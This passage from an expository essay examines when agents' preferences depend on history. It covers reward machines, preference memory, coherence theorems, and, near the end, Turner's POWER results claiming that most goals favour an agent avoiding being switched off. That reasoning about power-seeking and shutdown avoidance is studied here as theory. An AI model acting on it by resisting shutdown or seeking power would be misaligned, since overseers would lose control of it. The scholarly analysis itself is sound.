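Limits on averages cause a similar problem. Suppose a taxi firm wants to maximize its earnings but can be late for at most 10% of trips. Schedule A earns $50 an hour and is never late, and schedule B earns $100 an hour but is late for 20% of trips. The firm has to choose A. Now suppose a daily coin toss forces it to use A on half of all days. If it uses B on the other days, it earns $75 an hour on average and is late for 10% of trips, so it prefers B for those days. The independence axiom forbids this reversal, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses a similar one to show that constrained goals can violate the axiom. A limit on each trajectory, such as "never be late more than three times", would only require adding a count of late trips to the state.

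Memory also fails to help an agent that gives one objective strict priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that the agent will accept no chance of it, however small, in exchange for any benefit. This violates continuity, because if one safe outcome is better than another, no mix of the better one with the disaster is exactly as good as the worse one. The paper keeps the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and memorylessness, and proves that the agent's rewards must then be lists of numbers. The agent compares the first numbers, such as those for safety, and looks at the next only to break a tie. Its preferences already ignore the past, so adding the past to the state would not change them.

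### Attitudes to risk

Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than an even chance of $2,000,000 or nothing. Economists usually model this with a utility function that rises more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate prove that a designer cannot get the same effect by choosing a different Markov reward if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories alike must then give totals that differ only in their scale and starting point, so changing the reward cannot reproduce the utility function's curve.

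Adding a running total to the state fixes this, as it did for the gambler, although with discounting the state must also include the current discount. An exponential utility of an undiscounted total doesn't need the running total, because the total so far doesn't affect which future is preferred, even though the utility isn't a sum of per-step rewards.

Skalse and Abate note an exception to their result. If the environment is shaped like a tree, with only one path to each state, a Markov reward can produce any function of the total. The full-history construction turns every environment into such a tree. They object that the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and that the reward would not carry over to another environment. A running total largely avoids this objection, since the designer can define it without knowing how the environment works.

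A penalty for variance is harder to capture by adding to the state. In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is large, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. The paper recommends adding the earlier reward to the state. A Markov reward can then pick out the best policy, but it can't reproduce the whole ranking. If the penalty is four times the variance, a certain total of 0 scores 0 and a certain total of 1 scores 1, while an even chance of either scores ½ − 4 × ¼ = −½. Expected utility can't rank a gamble below both of its possible results.

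### What could have happened

Skalse and Abate call a task "modal" if it depends on what is possible as well as on what happens. Their example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it does. They represent such a task with a reward that depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities.

In any one environment, an ordinary Markov reward can rank policies the same way the task does. The designer works out which states the agent can return from and penalizes the others. But if the task's dependence on the transition probabilities makes a real difference, no single Markov reward does this in every environment. Abel and colleagues found the same pattern with sets of acceptable policies and with orderings. A designer can express some of these tasks in each of several environments separately, but not with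 one reward function for all of them.

Adding the history to the state does not solve this. Suppose there are two copies of the two-door building, and the door of room A locks behind anyone who enters in only one of them. In each building, an agent comes in by the front door, enters room A and stays there. The two trajectories are identical, but only one of the agents could have gone back. A reward calculated from the history gives both the same total, however complete the history is. If an agent had tried the handle, its history would show whether the door was locked, but it may never have tried.

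The modeler can still enlarge the state by adding whether the door is locked, but this is a fact about the building and not a memory. If the agent is always in the same building, its location already determines whether it can leave, so the modeler doesn't need to add anything.

This limit is more serious when the designer doesn't know the environment in advance. Skalse and Abate consider it serious because a major purpose of reinforcement learning is to let agents pursue tasks in unknown environments. They also suggest that an agent trained in a simulation may be safer in the real world if it avoids states from which it could easily get into danger, since the simulation may underestimate the risks.

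Pitis points out that people, too, often consider what else might have happened when they judge a course of events. For example, someone who stayed home by choice and someone who was locked in without noticing may have spent identical evenings, but many people would rather have been the one who could leave. Even if the state included the whole history of the evening, it would be the same for both people.

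## The smallest memory a preference needs

A state that contains the whole history usually holds far more information than a preference requires. The two-door agent needs to know which door it used, but not how long it stood in the hall. To find the smallest memory the preference needs, a modeler can start with complete histories and merge any two if the difference between them doesn't affect the agent's preferences about what happens next.

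### When two pasts are equivalent

Computer scientists use the same test to work out how much memory a machine needs to recognize a set L of strings, that is, to tell whether any given string is in L. For example, L could be all strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's. Two strings are equivalent if adding the same ending to both always gives either two strings in L or two strings outside it. The example has two classes of equivalent strings, those with an even number of a's and those with an odd number. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that a machine with finitely many internal states can recognize L exactly when the number of classes is finite. The smallest such machine has one state for each class.

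For a preference, histories play the role of strings and continuations play the role of endings. Two histories are equivalent if they end in the same state of the base description (the one the modeler starts from) and the agent treats every common continuation the same way after both. The smallest addition the modeler needs to make to the base description is a record of the history's equivalence class, called the preference memory.

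In the two-door example, with only the room in the base description, the histories that end in the hall fall into two classes. The continuation "enter room A" is worth 1 after the front door and 0 after the side door, so the agent needs to remember only whether it used the front door. Once it is in a room, it has no choices left and no longer needs that memory. Five states are therefore enough (outside, two versions of the hall, and the two rooms). With these five states, the reward has to be attached to a step, such as entering room A from "hall, by the front door". If the modeler wants to assign utility to final states instead, each room also needs two versions, which gives the seven states of the earlier model.

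The coffee robot, which earns a reward only for serving coffee that someone has requested, also needs one yes-or-no memory. Suppose the base description records only what is happening at the moment, and a second request changes nothing while the first is outstanding. However long the history is, it belongs to one of two classes, with or without an outstanding request, and the robot can keep track of them with a simple rule:

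outstanding now = requested now, or outstanding before and not served now

If the task changes slightly, so that the robot has to serve one cup for every request, the robot must remember how many cups it owes, and there is no upper limit on that number.

A preference for visiting the left room more often than the right room also has no limit on the memory it needs. Suppose the agent returns to a corridor after each visit, and let d be its visits to the left room minus its visits to the right. Histories with different values of d are never equivalent, because some continuation always separates them. For example, if d is 5 after one history and 3 after another, three more visits to the right room bring d to 2 and 0, so only the first history has more visits to the left room. There are infinitely many classes, although a single integer, d, is enough to record the class.

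If the agent knows when it will stop, it can often remember less. Suppose it makes exactly ten visits. After eight visits, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible histories and nine possible values of d, but the agent needs to distinguish only four classes. If d is 4 or more, it is certain to succeed, and if d is −2 or less, it is certain to fail. If d is 2, it must visit the left room at least once more to succeed, and if d is 0, it must visit the left room twice more.

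The test has to look at continuations, because two histories can be equally good so far and still differ in what should come next. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, group experiences into one state when the agent finds them equally desirable, and note that these states are not necessarily Markov. For example, under one goal they consider, an agent values an observation only when it follows a certain action. If a bell is worth a point right after the agent presses a lever, neither pressing the lever nor waiting earns anything by itself, but a bell that comes next adds a point only after the press.

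### Haskell's conditions for merging histories

Haskell applies this kind of test to a person with history-dependent preferences, who consumes some amount in each of a finite number of periods. The physical state, such as whether the economy is growing, changes at random and does not depend on what he consumes. A plan specifies how much he will consume in each period, given the physical states that have occurred by then. The person can compare two plans after the same history, and also the same plan after two different histories, such as a traumatic one and a happy one.

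Two histories h and h′ of the same length are equivalent if they meet three conditions:

- **Same physical state:** both histories end in it.
- **Same evaluation:** for every plan f, the person is indifferent between f after h and f after h′.
- **Same after every extension:** if he consumes the same amount after both histories and the same physical state follows, the two longer histories are also equivalent.

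The condition on extensions refers to equivalence one period later, so the definition works backward from the end, where two complete histories are equivalent if they have the same utility. Without the condition on extensions, a modeler might merge two histories that separate again after the next step, and the merged state would not determine which state comes next.

A habit, like the smoker's stock, can be the same after different histories. Suppose a person's habit z moves halfway toward his consumption c in each period, so the next habit is ½z + ½c, and his enjoyment depends on c − z. If he starts with a habit of 8, he ends with a habit of 8 whether he consumes 4 and then 10 or consumes 8 twice. If the physical state is also the same, the two histories meet all three conditions, because the habits will stay equal under any common plan.

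Haskell's representation theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, the merged histories can serve as the states of a model that works one period at a time. If x is the merged state, the utility of consuming c and then following the rest of a plan is

U = W(x, c, M(x, next period's utilities))

The function M turns the uncertain utilities of the next period into a single number, and W combines this number with present consumption, c. In the standard model, M is the expected value, and W discounts it and adds it to the enjoyment of c. Here both functions may depend on x, so a run of bad luck can make the person more cautious.

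Haskell also proves that this is the smallest memory that works. Any other workable summary of the past must include the physical state, determine the value of every plan, and be updatable from its previous value and the latest step. If two histories have the same summary, they end in the same physical state and give every plan the same value. Their summaries stay equal after any common step, so the same is true in every later period. The two histories therefore meet all of Haskell's conditions for merging them. So any such summary must separate all the histories that Haskell's does, though it may separate more, as a complete diary of past consumption would.

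### What the result assumes

The theorem requires the person's comparisons to be complete, transitive and continuous. He must also be dynamically consistent, which rules out someone who plans every morning to start work tomorrow and then changes his mind. The theorem also assumes that present consumption does not affect how he ranks future risks and, as a technical condition, that for every risky future there is a riskless one he considers equally good.

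Another axiom is that if two options leave the person equally well placed in the next period, he prefers the one with more consumption now. This excludes agents, such as the two-door agent, that rank complete trajectories by the same utility function at every date. Such an agent has already counted today's consumption when it evaluates tomorrow's position, so it would be indifferent between the two options. The merging conditions and the argument that no smaller summary works still make sense for the two-door agent, because neither relies on the axiom.

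The process must also have a last period. Haskell leaves infinite horizons to future work. They can cause problems, as in the example of the left and right rooms, where the agent needs finitely many classes for any fixed number of visits, but the number of classes grows without limit as the visits increase.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the merged state may not be enough to find the best plan. Two people may have the same habit and the same preferences, but if one has used up his credit, he has fewer options. When Haskell turns to optimal plans, he therefore assumes that the merged state also determines which options are available. If it doesn't, the modeler must add the missing facts about the past to the state.

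Haskell's result also depends on a fixed utility scale, and on this scale "smallest" can be larger than choices require. Suppose enjoyment is exactly c − z, two periods remain, and both count equally. If the person consumes c₁ and then c₂, his total is

(c₁ − z) + (c₂ − ½z − ½c₁) = ½c₁ + c₂ − 1.5z

A habit of 2 lowers the total by 3, and a habit of 6 lowers it by 9. The difference is 6 whatever the plan, so two people with these habits would always make the same choices. Haskell's conditions still distinguish them because one is worse off than the other. A modeler who scored plans by ½c₁ + c₂ could predict every remaining choice without any memory of the habit. Haskell's proof does not rule this out, since it covers only summaries that reproduce the original utilities. The larger memory is useful for knowing how well off the person is, but not for predicting what he will do.

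Preference memory in Haskell's sense can include what a person has learned. In one of Haskell's examples, each disaster makes a person think another is more likely, and the anxiety also makes their life less pleasant. They may save more because they expect trouble or because they feel worse, and their behavior may not reveal which. A person's preference between plans can therefore depend on the past even if their tastes have never changed.

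### From summaries to formulas

Decision theorists were adding summaries of the past to the state long before Haskell. In *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, II*, Kreps (1977) continued his earlier work on agents whose utility need not be a sum of rewards. The central idea is a summary, such as the gambler's running total, with enough information about past rewards that, in well-behaved problems, some optimal strategy depends only on the present state and the summary. Kreps also studied when a single rule stays optimal in every period, which requires the structure of the preferences to stay the same over time. The paper includes an example showing that his definition of this condition does not suit generalizations of the long-run average reward.

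A modeler still has to find a suitable summary, which can be difficult when the task involves several events in a particular order. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove proposed a way to automate this. The modeler describes the behavior she wants to reward using formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language with expressions such as "previously" and "since", and gives each formula a value. For example, a formula might be true when the robot is serving coffee, someone asked for it earlier, and the robot has not served any since. Their algorithm then enlarges the set of states so that the reward is Markov and standard methods can find the best policy.

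The formulas can include deadlines. *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) considers requests that the agent must answer within a given number of steps. If the limit is five steps and a new request replaces the old one, six classes are enough: one for no outstanding request, and one for each number of steps left, from one to five. A longer deadline needs more memory, even though the formula looks almost the same.

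### Reward machines

In *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), the designer specifies the memory directly. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states, one of which is the starting state, and it may have final states that end the task. A labeling function identifies which important events have just occurred, such as reaching the coffee machine. One rule uses these events to determine the next internal state, and another determines the reward. In the simplest version, each combination of internal state and events has a fixed numerical reward. In the general version, each internal state has its own Markov reward function.

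One of their machines rewards an agent for taking coffee to an office without stepping on any of the decorations along the way:

| Internal state | Event | Next internal state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Breaks a decoration | Finished | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office, breaking nothing | Finished | 1 |
| Has coffee | Breaks a decoration | Finished | 0 |

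Any other event leaves the internal state unchanged. The agent earns nothing for passing through the office before it has found the coffee, but earns 1 for passing through again with the coffee, even though the step may be exactly the same. To make the reward Markov, the modeler combines the agent's location with the machine's internal state. For a building with 100 squares, this gives 300 combined states.

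"Finished" covers both success and failure. The two cases are equivalent because the machine has already given out the reward by then and no later event will earn anything.

A reward machine needs only one internal state to represent any Markov reward. With more states, it can represent any reward that depends on which of finitely many regular expressions describes the history. A regular expression is a pattern built from sequences, alternatives and repetitions, such as "coffee, then anything except a decoration, then the office". A reward machine can represent the preferences of both the two-door agent and the robot that waits for a request. It cannot count visits without limit, so it cannot represent the preference for the left room over the right. If the designer sets a maximum of ten visits, finitely many states are enough, but this is a different task.

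A machine can work and still have more internal states than it needs. A designer might use separate states for coffee from the kitchen and coffee from the lobby, even though the same rewards follow either one. Applying the Myhill–Nerode test to these states shows that she can merge them.

### Learning the memory from experience

An agent that doesn't know the rule behind its rewards can sometimes discover what it needs to remember. Gaon and Brafman combine ordinary reinforcement learning with methods for learning automata, which are machines with finitely many internal states. One of these methods, L*, keeps a list of histories and a list of test endings. It treats two histories as equivalent until a test ending distinguishes them.

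In the coffee example, L* might start with the hypothesis that no history earns a reward. When the agent happens to serve coffee after a request, the reward disproves this hypothesis, and L* adds "serve coffee" to its test endings. This ending separates histories with an outstanding request from those without one. Gaon and Brafman's automaton also needs a third state to signal that the robot has just earned a reward, whereas a reward machine can attach the reward to the step.

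L* was designed for a learner that can ask a teacher whether a given string fits the pattern. The agent has no teacher, so it has to act out the history and see whether it earns a reward. This may take many attempts if the surroundings are unpredictable. In Gaon and Brafman's experiments, the agent gave up after a set number of attempts and assumed that the answer was no. They prove that the agent will eventually find an optimal policy, but not how long this will take, if a finite automaton can describe the reward, the underlying learning method is sound, and the agent always has some minimum chance of trying each action.

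Their other method starts with a tree that has a separate branch for each history the agent has experienced, much like the full-history construction. It then merges states whenever the evidence allows. Histories the agent has never tried inherit the rewards of those they are merged with, so a wrong merge early on can spoil the later ones. Gaon and Brafman cite earlier proofs that learning the exact automaton from an arbitrary set of examples is computationally hard.

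Random variation in rewards creates a further problem. In the mining example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, delivering platinum might earn a reward of 1 on one occasion and 0.95 on another because prices change. A method that assumes exact rewards will treat the difference as an effect of past events. It may add more and more internal states, or fail to find a machine that fits.

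The paper replaces each exact reward with a probability distribution and looks for the smallest machine whose average rewards are close enough to what the agent has received. The agent must know in advance how much rewards can vary, and the variation must not hide a real difference between two averages. For example, the method cannot reliably distinguish a reward spread evenly between 0 and 1 from one spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2, because every value in the narrower range also lies in the wider one.

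Two machines that give the same average reward after every sequence of events have the same optimal policies, so the method can ignore other differences between their reward distributions. But a miner who dislikes risk would need to remember which ore she was carrying if two ores had the same average price and one's price was steadier.

An agent may also need memory to earn a reward that doesn't depend on its history. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sent the agent back to the start, but the path stayed the same. The basic reward was 1 for reaching the end. This preference is Markov because it doesn't depend on how the agent got there, but the agents had to remember where the path was. With this reward, agents without memory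 succeeded at most 6% of the time, while the best agents with memory, helped by a bonus for exploring, succeeded 63% of the time.

### How much history dependence is there?

Once the modeler has chosen a base description, how much a preference depends on the past is well defined. One measure is the largest number of classes of histories that share a base state. In the counts below, two histories belong to the same class if the agent ranks what can follow them in the same way.

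| Preference | Base description | Most classes in one base state |
|---|---|---|
| Room depends on the door used | Present room | 2 |
| Room depends on the door used | Present room and door used | 1 |
| Serve coffee only if requested | Present events | 2 |
| Serve coffee only if requested | Present events and any outstanding request | 1 |
| Visit the left room more often | Present room | No limit |
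| Visit the left room more often | Present room and difference in visits | 1 |

A count of 1 means the preference is Markov. Changing the base description can reverse which of two preferences needs more memory. If the base description includes the door but not the coffee request, the two-door agent needs no memory and the coffee robot does. If it includes the request but not the door, the reverse is true.

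Haskell's method also takes the base description, here the physical state, as given. It merges only what the modeler adds to that state. In several of his examples, the preference memory includes wealth because richer people in the model enjoy consumption more, but he notes that wealth often appears as a physical constraint. If a modeler put wealth in the physical state instead, the same preferences would need less memory.

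We can do without a base description by merging histories whenever the agent treats their continuations alike, regardless of where they end. The resulting classes contain everything the preference requires, but they do not separate facts about the past from facts about the present. Suppose one agent wants room A if the hall light is on, and another wants room A if it came in by the front door. Just before the choice, each preference divides the possible histories into two classes, although only the second preference is about the past.

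## How adding memory removes predictions about behavior

The claim that an agent maximizes utility has empirical content only if it rules out some behavior, meaning behavior that no permitted utility function would make optimal. When a modeler adds a fact about the past to the state, a utility function can distinguish situations it previously had to treat alike, so the claim rules out less behavior. If the modeler can add the whole history, the claim rules out no behavior.

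Suppose the two-door building had ten doors, and the agent could go from any of them into room A or room B. A policy picks a room for each door, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. Assume the agent is never indifferent between the final states it can choose from. If the final state is only the room, two policies can be optimal, "always A" and "always B". If the final state also includes whether the agent came in on the north or the south side, four can be optimal, because the agent's preferred room can depend on the side. If it includes the exact door, all 1,024 policies can be optimal.

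### A utility function for every policy

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe that makes any policy optimal. Take a policy that specifies one action after each history h, and let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the policy at all T steps collects T points, the highest possible total, and each departure lowers the total by one. In the full-history model, the final state contains every action, so this total, the number of steps at which the agent followed the policy, is also a utility over final states.

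The construction needs a small change if the agent can affect how long the process lasts. Suppose the process can run for 100 steps, but the policy presses a stop button at step 3 and so earns 3 points. An agent that didn't press the button would lose one point but could then follow the policy for 97 more steps, for a total of 99 points. A co-author of an earlier paper containing the construction pointed out that the utility function should therefore give no points after the first departure from the policy.

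Shah applies the recipe to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. The recipe also works for Yudkowsky's pizza diner, since a utility function can award a point for each swap. Nobody can exploit these agents, because they lose no utility under the functions constructed for them.

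Shah argues that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content because it tells someone with beliefs and a consistent ranking of outcomes how to choose between gambles. But in a world without chance, the axioms about gambles don't constrain the agent's choices, and the theorem requires only that the agent's preferences be transitive. An observer who sees only which history the agent chose can always attribute transitive preferences to the agent by ranking that history first.

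Shah criticizes the inference from "this AI is intelligent" to "this AI pursues goals", and from there to danger. One argument he criticizes is that a superintelligent AI with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. If a utility function gives each history a 1 or a 0, one slight error would be to give a 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe, and that would not be a catastrophe. Shah agrees that no one would deliberately build the twitching robot, but he says this is a fact about the people who build AI and does not follow from the theorem.

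AI Impacts objects that being able to rationalize an agent's behavior does not show that the agent's own preferences are coherent. This objection is a good reason to look inside the agent, but it does not restore any prediction about behavior alone.

### A theorem about final states

Limiting what utility can depend on restores predictions about behavior. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth (2024) considers a process with a fixed number of steps, in which the current state and action determine the next state and only the final state has value. A policy chooses each action based on the current state and the time, and an optimal policy must choose well from every state, including those the agent would never reach.

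A utility function that values all final states equally makes every policy optimal, so Wentworth excludes it. He proves that some policies are not optimal for any other utility function. For example, suppose an agent can move between any of three rooms or stay where it is, and its policy is always to stay. Staying in room A when it could move to B is optimal only if u(A) is at least u(B), and staying in B when it could move to A is optimal only if u(B) is at least u(A). The same reasoning applies to room C, so all three rooms must have the same value.

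To extend this to longer processes, let F(s) be the final state that an agent reaches if it follows the policy from state s, where s includes the time. Suppose the policy moves to x when it could have moved to y. If the policy is optimal, then

u(F(x)) ≥ u(F(y))

For a policy to be optimal, the agent must not be able to do better by moving to a different available state y and following the policy from there. Each choice the policy makes therefore gives inequalities that the utility function must satisfy. If a utility function satisfies all of them, the policy is optimal, because working backward from the last step shows that no change of action ever helps.

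Now draw an arrow from final state X to final state Y whenever one of these inequalities requires u(X) ≥ u(Y). There are two possibilities:

- Arrows lead from every final state to every other, perhaps through several steps. All final states must then have the same value, so the policy is optimal only for the utility function that Wentworth set aside.
- For some pair X and Y, no chain of arrows leads from Y to X. Give the value 1 to X and to every final state from which arrows lead to X, and give 0 to the rest, including Y. No arrow runs from a 0 to a 1, so this utility function satisfies every inequality and makes the policy optimal.

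With three rooms and one move, there are 3³ = 27 policies. The theorem rules out the six in which no two starting rooms lead to the same room. If the agent is never indifferent between two rooms, the theorem leaves only the three policies that lead to the same room from every starting room.

The proof requires that the agent receive no reward before the final step. If the modeler can freely choose rewards for earlier steps, they can make any policy optimal by attaching a large enough reward to whatever it does at each step, much as in Shah's recipe. Wentworth compares this to physics, where someone who can place electric charges anywhere can produce any field, but the field in a region without charges must satisfy strict equations. He likewise expects coherence to constrain an agent only during stretches when nothing it cares about is happening yet.

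The theorem has an approximate version. If a policy always comes within ε of the best available value but chooses x over y in one place and y over x in another, the values of x and y differ by at most ε. But Wentworth warns that the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in.

### When paths no longer merge

A commenter asked Wentworth about an agent that cares about the final state and the state at one earlier time. A modeler could copy the earlier state into every later one, which would turn this preference into a utility over final states. The commenter asked why, if the theorem allows that, it doesn't also cover rewards at every step. Wentworth replied that the theorem could cover occasional rewards, but would rule out behavior only if there were long stretches without rewards.

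The commenter then tried the idea on a building with two doors. In this version, the agent can go from either door into either room without passing through a hall, so even a policy that responds only to the present state can choose a different room for each door. The policy "room A from the front door, room B from the side door" chooses A over B in one place and B over A in the other, so it is optimal only if the two rooms are equally good.

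If the final state also includes the door, the inequalities no longer conflict, because no final state can be reached from both doors. When the commenter gave a bonus of 3 to histories in which the agent goes straight ahead, the policy became the best one.

The commenter concluded, and Wentworth agreed, that two choices count as the same only if paths merge, and that paths never merge if every state contains its own history.

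When states contain their histories, the theorem rules out no policy, provided the agent has at least one choice. The possible paths form a tree, with only one way to reach each state. For any policy, the path to each final state contains some number of departures from that policy. Each arrow in the theorem's test runs from a final state to one with exactly one more departure, so no chain of arrows can lead back to its start. A utility function that subtracts a point for each departure satisfies every inequality. Apart from a constant, this is Shah's utility function, and it makes the policy optimal however strange the policy is.

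### States that never recur

This problem also arises without added memory if the state describes the real world in enough detail. Richard Ngo argued in 2019 that real agents never return to exactly the same state. His example is a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the states are cities, the traveler has paid $150 to end up where she began. But she is now slightly older, may be sunburned and remembers the trip, and the sun has moved. If the state includes these details, she never returned to it, so her three choices don't reveal circular preferences.

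Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts one a second later need not be inconsistent, because the second offer leads to a different state, in which the person has an ice cream and remembers having refused one. We would normally call this person inconsistent because we ignore such differences, just as we ignore the exact pattern of static on a television screen. Ngo argues that no coherence theorem requires an agent to ignore them. Wentworth's theorem relies on different paths leading to the same state, which happens only if the modeler leaves such details out of the states.

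Ngo also raised an objection that applies even to coarse states. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything, and if we exclude agents that are indifferent "too often", we have to choose a cutoff. Alexander Turner, who studies which behavior most goals favor, replied that exact ties almost never occur if rewards are drawn from a continuous probability distribution. He granted that choosing the distribution is still somewhat subjective.

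### What most goals favor

Even if every policy has some utility function that favors it, most utility functions might favor the same kind of behavior. Philosophers and AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. For example, an agent can achieve very little once it is switched off, so agents with many different goals might have a reason to stay on.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into mathematics. They define an agent's power in a state s as its average ability to achieve a range of goals, where each goal is a reward function over states:

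POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards the agent can get from s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can't control it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of ½, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can choose between two others and stay in the one it prefers has a POWER of ⅔, the average of the larger of two numbers. With n states to choose from, the POWER is n/(n + 1).

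Chess programs show a similar effect. Don Beal and Martin Smith had programs assign positions random values instead of evaluating them. Programs that searched more moves ahead still beat those that searched fewer. If a move leads to many positions, one of them is more likely to have a very high random value. Programs that searched further ahead therefore tended to keep many moves available, which is a good idea in chess.

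### A log that affects nothing else

In 2021, a commenter called Ofer pointed out to Turner that POWER depends on how the modeler describes the state. If the modeler adds a log of the agent's actions that affects nothing else, the possible paths form a tree, however complicated the environment is. If the agent always has the same number of actions, the tree branches equally everywhere, so with independent rewards every state has the same POWER. If the process has a last step, this holds for states at the same time step. Ofer thought it made no sense for such a log to destroy the case for instrumental convergence.

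In a small example, an agent has two buttons, X and Y, and chooses one to press on each of two turns. If it presses X first, it switches itself off, and its second press does nothing. If it presses Y first, it stays on, and its second press takes it to the left or the right room, where it remains. Only the final state counts.

Without the log, there are three final states: off, left and right. Switching off leaves one of them available, and staying on leaves two. With the log, "off" becomes two states, "off, pressed XX" and "off, pressed XY", because the log records which button the agent presses after switching itself off, even though the buttons no longer do anything else. If each of the four final states has an independent random value, the agent has as much to choose from after switching itself off as after staying on.

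| How goals assign value | Average best value after switching off | Average best value after staying on | Share of goals that favor staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently to each original state | ½ | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| Independently to each state with its log | ⅔ | ⅔ | ½ |
| As in the first row, ignoring the log | ½ | ⅔ | ⅔ |

Turner's reply corresponds to the last row. He accepted that POWER becomes equal once goals assign independent values to the logged states. But adding the log does not turn the modeler's earlier goals into goals of that kind. Those earlier goals give "off, pressed XX" and "off, pressed XY" the same value and favor the same actions as before.

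The gap between the rows grows quickly with the number of choices. If an agent that stays on makes ten two-way choices that can lead to 1,024 different rooms, then 1,024 out of every 1,025 goals over the original states favor staying on. If every logged state has an independent value, the share is still half.

Turner also argued that a log makes it much easier to write down goals that favor odd behavior. Someone who wants Pac-Man to begin by circling the level counterclockwise can reward a log that starts with those moves. It is harder to write a reward that has this effect but depends only on the positions in the game.

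Ofer asked why the log, a tiny part of the environment, should have any special status, and noted that a security camera in the room could also record everything the agent does. Turner answered that a camera would record nothing more once the agent was blown up, whereas the log would keep recording its choices, which he called supernatural. Ofer replied that the agent might survive while its robot body was shut in a box, and that its choices could still leave traces. The argument depends only on whether someone could work out the agent's past actions from the present state. Turner said he found the camera example interesting, but they did not settle the question.

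Ofer and Turner agreed on how POWER behaves but disagreed about which goals a claim about "most goals" should cover. Ofer wanted to give more weight to goals with short descriptions, but Turner doubted that this would exclude goals about the log, since some of those are simple too.

### States, observations and actions

Later that year, Turner compared three things that utility might depend on. In his example, an agent looks at a grid of black and white pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and nothing it does afterward changes the picture. If it flips pixel 2 first, it survives.

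Turner takes any utility function and considers every way of reassigning its values among the possible outcomes. If dying leaves one outcome available and surviving leaves N, then surviving is at least as good as dying under at least N out of every N + 1 of the resulting functions. The table shows this bound for a grid of four pixels.

| Utility depends on | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Variants that favor surviving |
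|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 8 | At least 8 in 9 |
| Everything the agent observes | 1 | 4⁴⁹ ≈ 3 × 10²⁹ | All but about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Everything it observes and does | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | As many as favor dying |

A surviving agent can end with only eight possible pictures, not the 16 Turner counts, because each step flips exactly one pixel and the number of changed pixels after 50 steps is therefore even. Turner's count would make the first share 16 in 17, but the correction doesn't affect his comparison.

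Adding memory can strengthen a tendency or remove it, depending on what is recorded. A history of observations contains far more memory than a final state, and using one makes the tendency to survive much stronger. The extra memory divides the surviving agent's outcomes into a vast number of new ones, while a dead agent still has only one because it always sees the same thing. Recording actions as well removes the tendency, because it also divides the dead agent's single outcome, even though its actions change nothing.

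Turner adds that a modeler can convert the last case into the one before it by including the agent's previous action in its next observation. So if the screen also showed which pixel the agent had just tried to flip, the strongest tendency in the table would disappear. He concludes that the best policy for a random utility function would then usually look like random twitching, like that of Shah's robot.

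These shares count the ways of shuffling a utility function's values, which is not how AIs are built. In 2023, Turner added a note to his comparison calling its technical claims correct but irrelevant to AI alignment in practice. He explained that training rewards are not the resulting AI's goals and that real AI systems do not follow optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli had already dropped the assumptions that the agent behaves optimally and can see the whole state. They found similar tendencies in many kinds of decision-making that can be redirected by changing the target.

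### The description and the permitted utilities

Enlarging the state removes a prediction only if utility functions may use the new information. Suppose the final state records which of the ten doors the agent used, but every permitted utility function gives room A the same value whichever door was used, and likewise for room B. Then "always A" and "always B" are still the only policies that can be optimal for an agent that isn't indifferent between the rooms, so adding the door to the state removes no predictions.

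A prediction therefore depends on both how states are described and which utility functions are permitted. Someone who predicts that an agent will not go around in circles, for example, has to explain why utility functions that reward doing so are excluded. A claim about what most goals favor also requires a way to weight the permitted utility functions.

Yudkowsky argued in a reply to Shah's essay that training supplies the restriction on preferences. In almost any environment where developers train an AI by reward, he said, the reward will depend on later outcomes. An AI that wasted effort going around in circles would score badly, so training would eliminate preferences for doing so. He thinks biological evolution works the same way.

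Another participant accepted this as a legitimate argument but pointed out that it combines two claims: that the agent cares about outcomes, and that an agent that cares about outcomes behaves in certain ways. The coherence theorems support only the second claim. He expected future AI systems to care almost entirely about outcomes but knew of no proof that they must.

He illustrated the gap with a pretend stock market in a high school class. The students enjoy making prices match their favorite funny numbers and don't care how much pretend money they end up with, so they leave easy profits for anyone who wants them. A critic replied that those students would soon run out of money, and anyone who traded consistently would then dominate the market. So whether the prices end up looking rational depends on whether anyone in the class wants the money.

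## Whether the complete physical present contains the past

Drawing an objective line between state-based and history-based preferences requires a definition of the state that doesn't depend on what a modeler chooses to track. The obvious candidate is the microstate, the complete physical condition of the world at a moment. But if the laws of physics can be run backward, the final microstate determines everything that led to it, so every preference about the past is also a preference about the final microstate.

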